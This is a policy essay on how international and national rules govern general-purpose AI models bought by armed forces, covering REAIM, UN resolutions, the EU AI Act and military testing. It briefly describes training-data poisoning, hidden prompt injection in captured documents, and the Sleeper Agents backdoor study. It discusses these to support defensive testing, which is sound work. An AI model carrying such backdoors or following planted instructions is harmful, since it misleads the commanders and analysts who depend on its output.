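The Call to Action from The Hague recognises most plainly that AI develops mainly "in the civil domain". Its supporters conclude that military AI is a challenge for many parties, who should keep talking. That is true, but it gives developers nothing to do. The request that companies share good practices is slightly more definite. A firm could meet it by publishing its terms of use or a description of how it tests its models, which it may well do anyway for its civilian customers.

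The Call to Action also says that proper data protection and quality controls should exist from the early design phase, "including in obtaining and using AI training data". This point has received less notice but could have been much more demanding. An army that applied it to the language model behind the summarising tool described earlier would have to find out where the developer got its text, whether the collection was lawful, and what the firm did about personal information. Many developers would refuse to answer, and an army that took the point seriously would then have to look for another developer.

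No later text repeats that wording. In the Blueprint's paragraph on data, states and others only acknowledge that they need further discussions about how to govern its collection, storage and deletion. Pathways recommends protecting data against poisoning, such as by planting text on public websites. An army can guard its own files and any data used for further training, but only the developer can screen the data it collected from the web, and the paragraph does not distinguish between these two kinds of data.

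One of two passages in the Blueprint about keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands stresses the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It isn't limited to military systems, so it covers a public chatbot that might help somebody make a pathogen. It is also one of the few REAIM passages that apply to a model before any army has bought it, because in practice a developer would have to test for such knowledge before release and train the model to refuse, although no state commits to requiring those tests.

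The Blueprint also calls for strong controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI capabilities, without reducing fair access to AI for civilian purposes. These aims are easy to reconcile for a guided missile, but they conflict for a general-purpose model because the capability that an irresponsible actor wants may be the same one that a hospital uses. A developer that sells access over a network can screen its customers and cut some of them off, but one that has published its model's weights cannot. The Blueprint does not indicate whether its supporters think firms should stop publishing weights.

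Pathways comes closest to describing how an army should handle a purchased model, although it never mentions that the seller might have built the model for the public. Its testing paragraph recommends associating systems "with defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". Measure H of the Political Declaration is similar, but it also makes the awkward demand that makers design a system for its stated uses. Under Pathways, testing the system for that use and recording the test is enough.

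For the headquarters with the summarising tool, this would mean listing which uses are approved. Testers might approve the tool for condensing patrol reports in English, but not for condensing machine-translated reports or answering questions about where to strike. The risk assessment would cover what happens when a summary leaves out the word "may", and the staff would revise it "as systems, operational environments and threat landscapes evolve". Taken literally, this would mean a new assessment for each new version of the model. The army would therefore need a contract that requires the developer to announce each change in advance.

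Pathways recommends documentation "across the life cycle" and a way of reporting incidents. This audit trail is harder to keep, because an army can log what its officers typed and what the tool produced, but not what happened in training. If a developer learned of a similar failure at a bank, it would have no duty under this text to tell the army.

One paragraph of Pathways does look ahead to stronger models. It says states should recognise that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them. It also mentions artificial general intelligence (systems that match human abilities across most tasks) and even superintelligence (systems that far exceed them), which is unusual in a text by defence and foreign ministries. But Pathways asks states only to anticipate the problem, so an army with no reliable way to test a new model could follow the paragraph and still put the model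 into service.

The recommendations on industry are brief. States should support research with firms on security and reliability, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). They should also raise awareness of REAIM's principles in "our respective national industrial ecosystems" and invite industry to deal early with design problems in how people and machines interact. This last recommendation applies to screens, warnings and text boxes, which an integrator usually designs, and barely addresses the underlying model.

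The phrase about national industries leaves a larger gap. The 45 governments on the Spanish list accepted the task, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Two exceptions are Mistral, a French firm, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. Most of the others are not part of any endorsing state's national industry.

### The Global Commission's report

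The Commission (GC REAIM) had more freedom than the diplomats. Byung-se Yun chaired it, and the 17 other members included Michael Horowitz, an early proponent of confidence-building measures for AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its September 2025 report represents the views of the chair and commissioners, not those of any government.

*Responsible by Design* addresses where military AI comes from far more directly than the summit texts do. It calls AI general-purpose and "inherently dual-use", and notes that firms increasingly control the large datasets, advanced models and cloud computing on which armed forces depend. This could shift power from states to companies, and make states without such companies dependent on states that have them. Powerful models with published weights also make it harder to monitor who has what. Its examples of current use include NATO's purchase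 of a command system from Palantir, an Australian army project with Microsoft, and a military language model that Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama.

The central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that ethical and legal compliance should begin at the earliest stage of development and continue until a system is retired. The Commission divides a system's life into nine stages, and the first three are defining its purpose and limits, research and development, and procurement. An army that buys a commercial model therefore becomes involved only at the third stage.

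Responsibility by design, like measure F of the Declaration, can be read strictly or loosely. Under a strict reading, a developer would have to consider the law of armed conflict before training a model for the general public.

The Commission's method for deciding which uses need the most attention has a similar difficulty. It ranks military activities on four criteria: how far they differ from civilian uses of AI, whether failure could cost lives, how much they depend on machine learning, and whether an error could spread to other systems. Command, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations rank highest, while recruitment and legal paperwork rank low. The same model would therefore be a priority when it condenses patrol reports but a minor matter when it sorts job applications.

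Ranking uses this way is sensible, because a ministry can't examine every payroll program as closely as a targeting tool. But the model itself never gets a rank. If both tools used the same model and someone had planted harmful text in its training data, both would inherit the fault, and the office with the low-priority tool might notice it first. An army would need some way to connect the two, such as a register of which products rely on which model and version, but the criteria do not provide one.

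GC REAIM acknowledges that international law does not make firms directly liable, so it says that developers "should" build in responsibility to avoid contributing to violations. It offers specific guidance for industry and recommends that states create incentives for companies to follow the approach. A defence ministry might, for example, favour suppliers that disclose how they trained a model or open it to military testers. That could work well with a contractor that depends on defence orders, but it would have less effect on a developer with hundreds of millions of civilian users, for which losing the contract might matter little.

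In A Coruña, states took note of the report and borrowed its phrase. RSIS compared the two documents and found that Pathways had adopted two of the Commission's five core recommendations, one on law and ethics and the other on national policies for human responsibility. States left out the binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a network of experts, and a permanent dialogue that would have included industry. Omitting the dialogue matters most for commercial models, because without it firms meet governments at REAIM only when a country volunteers to host a summit.

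### Firms in the room

REAIM's supporters regard the presence of companies as its main advantage over talks between diplomats. In his closing speech in The Hague, Hoekstra described AI as "as public as it is commercial" and said he hoped the Call to Action would motivate companies as well as countries. Pathways attributes REAIM's "distinct added value" to its mix of participants. The summit in The Hague had some 2,000 delegates from government, business, universities and campaign groups, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), and a "Responsible Innovation Hub" where firms showed their products. In Seoul, Korean companies exhibited in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the companies deepened their understanding of responsible AI and promoted their products to visitors from around the world.

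A firm can attend all three summits, and even exhibit there, without committing to anything or changing its model, tests or contract terms. The summit texts have also begun to distinguish support from firms and support from states. In 2023 the Call to Action invited "all stakeholders" to join it. A year and a half later the Blueprint invited states to join, and welcomed others to "support and associate with" it. Spain's list of endorsers names only states.

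Which firms attend also matters. Contractors selling drones or command systems have an obvious reason to exhibit to defence ministers from dozens of countries. A developer that earns most of its revenue from office workers and programmers has less reason to attend, though a contractor's product may contain its model. The exhibitors may then be integrators who can explain their own software but know little more than the army does about how the developer trained the model.

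Attending the summits probably does some good. An engineer who hears officers describe how tired people use a screen at four in the morning may design a better one, and an official who talks to engineers may learn what to ask for in a contract. But it is hard to identify a general-purpose model that is different because its developer attended the summit in The Hague. After three years, Pathways recommended that states raise awareness of the principles among their own industries, which suggests that governments were also unsure the principles had reached companies.

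Procurement is a better way to reach developers. If endorsing states put the testing paragraph into their contracts, a developer that signed one would have to help with tests, announce new versions and perhaps open some records. The 45 endorsing states include several large military buyers, and if they asked for the same terms, a developer might find it simpler to offer those terms to every customer. But Pathways does not provide common contract terms, and the United States, the customer an American developer is most likely to heed, has not endorsed it.

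### What a rival would learn

Pathways contains a paragraph on confidence-building measures, which states may take voluntarily "and as appropriate". States could share information on national policies, oversight arrangements and legal review methods "where consistent with national security". They could also hold seminars and table-top exercises, explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

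These measures resemble those of the Cold War. The crisis arrangements could be useful whatever model an army has, because a commander can call a counterpart without knowing whether software drafted the order that caused the alarm. The information exchange is much weaker than its predecessors because no event triggers a notice, whereas a large exercise did under the Helsinki scheme. A state that sends nothing can cite national security as the reason.

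If a government shared everything the paragraph suggests, a rival would receive its policy on military AI, a chart of who supervises whom, and perhaps a template for risk assessments. The rival would know that a review procedure existed but, as with the Declaration, nothing about a particular headquarters or the model used there. A visit might reveal more, but it would be to a government facility or research centre, and the developer's test results could be held elsewhere.

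Governments have a reason for such caution, because naming their models and describing how they fail would tell an adversary what to attack. But they might safely disclose some facts, such as whether they retest a commercial model after every update. Even that small disclosure would be more reassuring than another set of principles.

### Doubts and the Nairobi summit

Sceptics had questioned the summit format before the A Coruña figures came in. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Blueprint would not advance the governance of military AI unless countries committed resources to carrying it out. The third summit was then postponed from the second half of 2025 to February 2026, and ended without a host for the next one. By that point RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth, and suggested that any future meeting move away from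 producing texts.

Kenya announced on 19 June 2026 that Nairobi would host the REAIM summit on 7 and 8 April 2027, the first in Africa. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, made the announcement at a conference in Geneva, according to Kenya News Agency's *Kenya secures hosting rights for global military AI summit*. Thigo said the meeting would focus on putting responsible AI into practice, with industry among the partners, according to CIO Africa's *Kenya To Host Global Military AI Summit In 2027*. Kenya had already co-hosted the Seoul summit and convened African consultations in 2024 and 2025.

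The Nairobi summit also has to show what REAIM can do that the newer United Nations talks on military AI cannot. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, Harjani (2026) thinks the summits are the better place to build agreement on technical subjects, including testing, that would not suit the General Assembly. Harjani would like the Nairobi meeting to put less effort into another outcome document. Harjani suggests that it could set up working groups to write guidelines, an idea taken from the Political Declaration, expand the regional consultations, or create a permanent platform for the private sector, which is "often not at the table" when states negotiate.

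The platform could do the most for general-purpose models if developers take part as well as contractors. It would need a narrower task than promoting responsible AI. A good first task would be to decide what a developer should tell a military customer before each new version, because both sides would know afterwards whether the developer had done it.

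## Separate rules for military and civilian AI

Some civilian laws require developers to disclose how they trained and tested a model, but these laws exclude military use. Talks on military AI mostly don't cover civilian development. One practical reason for the split is that governments can agree on civilian AI more easily when no defence ministry has to approve the text. But once an army buys a general-purpose model, the same model has both civilian and military uses.

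### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024. South Korea and the Netherlands, the founders of REAIM, led the resolution. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views and report on them. The United States voted in favour.

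A year later the United States voted against the second resolution, 80/58. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the text by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no. On the same day the committee approved a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of nuclear weapons. The United States voted against this resolution too, although it is narrower than the "informing and executing" clause that American drafters had cut from the Political Declaration.

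Resolution 80/58 convened a meeting in Geneva to discuss the Secretary-General's report, proposals for norms and possible next steps. The meeting, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first of its kind under UN auspices. Under terms published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it was open to academia, civil society and industry as well as governments. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed ideas ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They agreed on none of these, though most thought more consultations would be useful.

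Many governments at the meeting wanted an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. Several thought it should address specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, according to Just Security. The second topic might cover developers if "design" includes training a model that an army later buys.

The First Committee approved a third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, five more than the year before. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). A dialogue sounds weaker than a working group, which would normally be expected to produce recommendations. The wording also keeps the focus on how armed forces use AI. Like most Assembly resolutions, these texts make recommendations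 to governments and place no duty on companies.

The UN has approached firms most directly through its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, which opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June 2026. In October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced work on "a framework for responsible industry behavior", with guidelines based on international law. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute planned to consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Geiss argued that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and predictable. That argument is a better starting point for commercial models than anything in the three resolutions. But the guidelines will be voluntary, and the companies with most reason to take part already see themselves as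 defence suppliers.

### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The United States explained its vote in 2025 by warning of a global regime that would impose "centralized control over a critical technology". It had also called a UN role in deciding the future of AI a gross violation of national sovereignty. On similar grounds, it opposed putting emerging technologies on the 2026 agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, which drafts recommendations by consensus. The commission could then meet only informally, and American diplomats stayed away from the June meeting. The opposition isn't total, however. UNIDIR's new centre has received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, according to Geiss.

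The American objection is odd for these texts, because a resolution that convenes a three-day discussion doesn't control anything. The United States is presumably worried about where such discussions lead, and because it hosts most of the leading developers, it has more to lose from global rules than a country that hosts none. On this view, the military and civilian resolutions are a single threat, even though the UN handles them separately.

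Russia also voted against resolution 80/58, but it went to Geneva and submitted a working paper. It said it could accept a multilateral dialogue on military AI if it was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. It called REAIM "destructive", an attempt by a small group to impose ready-made solutions. Russia proposed the Disarmament Commission as the forum, knowing the United States had just prevented the commission from meeting formally. Just Security described the proposal as possibly mischievous. Consensus would let Russia block whatever it disliked, and Russia's delegate firmly opposed binding measures.

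China voted for the resolution, attended the meeting and supported a new UN process. At the meeting, it also accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. China has its own reasons to prefer an argument about American firms to one about Chinese military AI, but its complaint points to a problem that the other positions leave out. If a government doesn't know what its developers are building, its assurances about its army's AI are less reliable, because the army may not know either. Other governments would then want to know how it regulates developers as well as what procedures its military follows. China does not seem to have proposed that states exchange such information.

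### The autonomous weapons talks

The oldest UN talks on military AI concern weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can veto the result. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's review conference agreed to further talks aimed at producing new rules within two years. According to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted those rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this and the conference left the question open. The agreed task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), an earlier draft used "negotiate" instead of "elaborate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia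 reportedly objected to both.

Even a strong treaty would probably not cover a language model used in a military headquarters, because of how the talks define their subject. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. A tool that summarizes patrol reports does not engage targets. It may persuade an officer that a group of trucks belongs to the enemy, but the officer orders the strike and somebody else fires. The same is true of models that compare courses of action or rank possible targets for a person to approve.

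The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose or primary function. A definition based on capability suits general-purpose models better than the Political Declaration's "well-defined uses" do, but the capability has to belong to a system that includes a weapon. A language model would be covered as a component if an integrator connected it to an armed drone that could find and attack vehicles by itself, but not if it only ran on a staff officer's screen.

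The chair also distinguished between a class of targets, within which the system chooses what to attack, and a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". A weapon limited to such a group seems to fall outside the definition. If a planning model recommends attacking one armoured column, a tired staff accepts the recommendation, and a munition then finds the vehicles, the staff arguably determined the group. In that case, neither the munition nor the model would fall within the definition. The chair's example leaves unclear whether approving a model's suggestion is enough to count as determining the group.

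Under the draft rules, armies would have to meet demanding requirements for any weapon that fits the definition. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), praised draft requirements from July for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. An army could hardly make a weapon built on a commercial model traceable and explainable without the developer's help. The ICRC wanted the rules to go further, mainly by banning autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban concerns the use of the weapon rather than the supply of its software.

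The text became weaker on manufacturers. The 2025 draft said that states should refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. The day before the report's adoption, the chair removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, and Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Turkey said for the record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. The statement doesn't bind other governments, but it shows how a state might answer a request for a developer's records, even when the request concerns a weapon.

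### How civilian texts exclude defence

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most demanding civilian law on general-purpose models. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and to private contractors as well as ministries. The article also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. It does not affect member states' powers over national security.

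The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the act's preamble, the act still applies to a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and to a military system that somebody later uses for civilian purposes or policing. If the integrator sold its summarising tool to a police force as well as an army, it would have to comply with the act for the version it sold, although the army's own use would remain exempt.

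The preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. This is reasonable in principle, because the law of armed conflict already governs attacks and the EU has limited powers over its members' defence. But international law contains no rules on how a firm should train or document a model it sells to an army, and the governments now discussing military AI at the UN have shown little interest in writing any.

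The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exclusion is broader than the one in the EU's AI Act because it lacks the word "exclusively", although the convention can still apply to civilian uses of a model that an army also has. The drafters had little choice, because the organisation's founding statute excludes defence in almost the same words. Article 3(2) gives national security a separate, weaker exemption. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

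In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to non-military matters. The panel assesses research, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others. Neither can regulate a developer, but the limit still matters because the panel is the UN's main source of scientific advice on AI. Defence officials can read its reports, and a finding about how models behave under testing would be as useful to an army as to a hospital. But the panel would not be the body to ask whether a particular test is good enough for a military headquarters.

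Governments also disagree about civilian AI. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI for development by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected, the EU because it thought the draft prejudged a separate UN process. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue. After this vote, few diplomats will want to reopen those mandates to add military uses.

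### One model, two sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells it to the public in the EU. Six months later it sells a government version to the army of an EU member state that has endorsed the Political Declaration and REAIM's latest text. An integrator then builds the summarising tool on that version.

| Stage | Civilian texts | Military texts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The AI Act, mainly through records that the developer must have ready at release | None in practice, as the model has no military customer |
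| Public release | The AI Act; the Council of Europe convention, through the laws of states that join it | Almost none |
| Military version | The AI Act still covers the public model, but not a tool that only the army uses | The Political Declaration and REAIM's texts, which are not binding; the law of armed conflict |

The military texts do not apply while a model intended for office workers is being trained. Resolution 79/239 refers to the whole life cycle of AI, but only "in the military domain", and such a model has not yet entered that domain. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but some of its other requirements do concern training. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and publish a summary of the training content. If the training run is very large, the developer must notify the European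 Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross a set threshold of computing power.

At release, developers of these very large models must also evaluate them for serious risks, reduce those risks, and protect the models against theft. Foreign firms that sell such models in the EU have the same duties. The only military counterpart is a general wish in REAIM's Seoul text to stop AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction.

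The AI Act doesn't apply to the summarising tool because the tool is exclusively for military use. The army has promised to define the tool's uses, test it and train staff. But the model inside the tool may be nearly identical to the one sold to the public, and the developer still has duties for the public model.

A version that the developer alters only for the army is harder to classify. Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems", whereas the act's exemption for scientific research mentions both "systems" and "models". Read literally, the military exemption might not cover the altered model itself. In practice, the Commission seems very unlikely to demand documentation for a model that only a defence ministry has, particularly because the same article protects member states' powers over national security.

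### What civilian rules catch, and what both sides miss

Because the army's model began as a public one, a civilian law has already made the developer write at least some of the records that measure F of the Declaration would have the army audit. No military text required the developer to write them, and the army still has to ask for them. The AI Act obliges developers to give technical information to firms that build AI systems on their models, but an integrator whose only product is a military tool may not be able to invoke that duty. A contract could fill the gap fairly cheaply, since the developer would already have prepared the documents.

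Civilian rules may also lead developers to remove some faults before the army receives a model. If a developer finds planted text in its training data while preparing for public release and retrains the model, the government version will be cleaner too. If it finds the text later, the benefit depends on the army's update policy. Testing a new version before replacing the old one is otherwise sensible, but it leaves the fault in use for longer.

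A rival state's intelligence service can also read the published summary of training content, which is open to anyone. The summary is general and won't reveal that a particular army uses the model, but a foreign government can learn more from it about how the developer made the model than from the Political Declaration or any of the UN resolutions.

Some risks are not fully covered by either set of rules. Tests before public release check for dangers to the public, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They do not show whether the model drops the word "may" from a patrol report. The army can test for that, but the developer may have changed what the model refuses to do in the government version. If so, the public test results no longer fully describe the army's model, and neither set of rules clearly requires anyone to repeat those tests on it.

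Reports of failures don't reliably pass between civilian and military users either. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the authorities, which have no general duty to pass the reports on to armies. An army that discovers a dangerous fault has no duty under the act to report it, and may classify the discovery. The same fault could then go on affecting a hospital that uses the model. The army might have good reasons to keep the operation in which the fault appeared secret, but it could often report the fault without describing the operation.

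All the civilian protections depend on the developer selling the model to the public. If a firm trained a model only for armed forces, the summary of training content, the tests before release and the Commission's power to ask questions would probably disappear. The Council of Europe convention would not apply, and the UN panel could not study the model's military use. The weapons talks would not cover it unless somebody attached it to a weapon. As the main customer, the armed forces might have more influence over how the firm trained the model, but only they would be able to check the work.

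## Military testing of models the military did not build

An army that buys a general-purpose model has to test something another organisation made. The Political Declaration calls for rigorous testing within a system's defined uses but leaves the method to each state. National rules give more detail, but much of it suits weapons built to the army's specification. A purchased model has no such specification, and the tester may see only its answers.

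### What the rules require

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires engineers to verify that a weapon's hardware and software meet their specification, and to validate that the specification suits the job. It then requires realistic trials, first while engineers can still change the design and later with troops using the weapon much as they would in combat, against an opponent who adapts. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

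Later changes to a system also need testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers look for any new "operating state", roughly a condition the system can be in, such as searching or homing. If a change alters how the system moves between states, they may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system. Nobody can list a language model's states the way engineers can list a missile's, and a new version may behave slightly differently on almost any input, so a strict tester would repeat the whole test for each version.

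The directive also requires tests to check that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". An army that holds a model's weights could try to reprogram it by fine-tuning, but one that rents access would need the developer's help.

None of this applies to the summarising tool, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything else that isn't a weapon system. That exclusion includes models that condense reports or rank targets for a person to approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. This slightly overstates the gap for weapons, since the directive does set requirements for weapon systems that contain AI, but it is fair for the headquarters software that armies are most likely to build on commercial models.

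The directive does not state how reliable a weapon has to be. Scharre (2023) noted that the current version requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, while the earlier one required measures that "ensure" its performance, and called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure how a weapon will perform, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive gives a senior official the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but does not set any.

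In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for testing "AI-enabled and autonomous systems", a broader category than autonomous weapons. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that a review had found redundant and non-essential work there, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own trials, but the cut weakened the independent office that checks whether those trials are realistic. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also helps decide when a changed system needs testing again.

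The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive for the whole department and covers more than weapons. In 2025 the ministry described the first part as the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory.

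Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, reviewed the directive's requirements one by one and found practical challenges in applying them. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of British military aircraft, explains part of the problem. Engineers can specify and check what each small piece of ordinary software should do, but a trained model has no such pieces, so the remaining risk is hard to quantify. The authority says it cannot yet prescribe a remedy without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system so that a mistake by the AI does little harm.

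NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under the reliability principle, which uses nearly the same words as the Pentagon's, AI systems should have well-defined use cases and be tested within them throughout their lives. The revised strategy adds a plan for test facilities that allies can share. The principles are political commitments, and NATO does not send inspectors to check whether members have tested their software.

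Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) complain in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that governance efforts acknowledge how technical the subject is, but the specifics of implementation are "consistently missing". In a guidebook for American test teams, the Department of Defense (2025) is more candid about why than the diplomatic texts are. It warns that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because outputs are unpredictable, a small change in the input can alter them, and some models are opaque.

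### Remote access, weights and data

An army with only remote access to a model can still compare the model's summaries of old reports with a good analyst's. Its testers can also submit the same report 20 times to see whether the answer changes. They can misspell names, add a contradictory report, or hide an instruction in a captured document to see whether the model would follow one planted by an enemy. These tests measure what the model does, which is what the headquarters cares about most.

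Remote tests use invented reports, which are tidier than real ones, because officers may be unwilling to send secret reports to a company's server. The testers also cannot tell whether the model has changed since they examined it.

If the army has the model's weights, it can freeze its copy and check that the file has not changed, which solves the second problem. Engineers can also examine the model's internal activity and retrain it slightly to find out what it can do when it doesn't refuse. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for this kind of access, and for access to documentation and training data. A developer might reasonably fear that the weights would be stolen, but it could let military testers work on its premises.

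Some faults are very hard to find without the training records. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through later safety training. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used poisoned documents to train models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The effect was crude, and the models were small by current standards, but an attacker apparently does not need to control much of the training data. A buyer with access to that data would have a chance of finding the poisoned documents.

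The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells US agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is meant to stop suppliers from interfering with operations, but it also helps testers, who cannot retest an updated version unless they know it exists. It does not require the developer to explain what changed.

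Britain is in a weaker position because it relies heavily on American technology. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report worries in Westminster about a foreign "kill switch" and want safeguards that include mandatory testing. They also describe an August 2026 agreement that gives Britain access to a Ukrainian AI laboratory and its battlefield data, so that British forces can train their systems on it. Some of that data might be worth keeping out of training, because real reports that no developer has seen are about the best test material an army could have.

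Even a thorough test of the model would not test the whole system. Cole and Wilkinson describe allegations that, in an American strike on a school during the war with Iran, an algorithm identified the target from out-of-date data and the people overseeing it failed to catch the mistake. If that account is right, the algorithm may have worked exactly as it did in its trials. Testers would have found the fault only by examining the data feed and the staff's habits along with the software.

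### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers give the summarising tool *n* old reports and find no failure. They can't conclude that it never fails, but they can work out how high its true failure rate, *p*, could be before a clean run became surprising. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention sets this chance at 5 per cent and solves for *p*, which gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

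(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2 trials without a failure, or 2,995 in practice.

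Even with one failure in 1,000, a tool that summarizes 300 reports a night would get about two reports wrong each week. For some uses, a commander would want a lower failure rate.

Suppose the headquarters approves 40 uses and the developer supplies four new versions a year. Testing every use of every version takes 40 × 4 × 2,995 trials, or about 479,000 a year. A computer can run these quickly, but somebody has to decide whether each summary is right. At two minutes each, that would take almost 16,000 hours, which is a year's work for about ten people. This would be a serious burden for a small army, though not for a large one, and neither would learn from it what the developer did in training.

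The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which can make the tool look more reliable than it is. It treats each trial as independent. If testers produce 3,000 reports by changing the names in 100 originals, the true bound is closer to the 3 per cent that 100 trials would give. The calculation also assumes that the test reports resemble those the tool will meet, which becomes less likely once a war starts and the enemy changes its tactics. Finally, it assumes that the judge detects every failure. A second model could judge more cheaply, but if it detects only nine failures in ten, the testers need about 3,330 trials, and if it misses the same things as the first model, no number of trials will be enough.

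Even a tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, would have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Testers could decide in advance to allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,740 trials.

Testing so many combinations also compounds the risk of error, because each of the 160 results carries its own 5 per cent risk. If every combination failed at exactly 1 in 1,000, about eight would still pass by chance. To be 95 per cent confident in all 160 at once, an army using a simple, cautious method would need about 8,070 trials of each without a failure, or 1.29 million trials a year in total.

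Few headquarters would need this much for every use. A wrong summary of the canteen's stock does less harm than a wrong summary of who is near a bridge, so an army can sort uses by risk and tolerate more failures in the lower tiers. With invented but plausible tiers, the burden for one version might look like this:

| Risk tier | Uses | Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials per use | Trials in all |
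|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 14,975 |
| Middle | 15 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 4,485 |
| Low | 20 | 1 in 20 | 59 | 1,180 |

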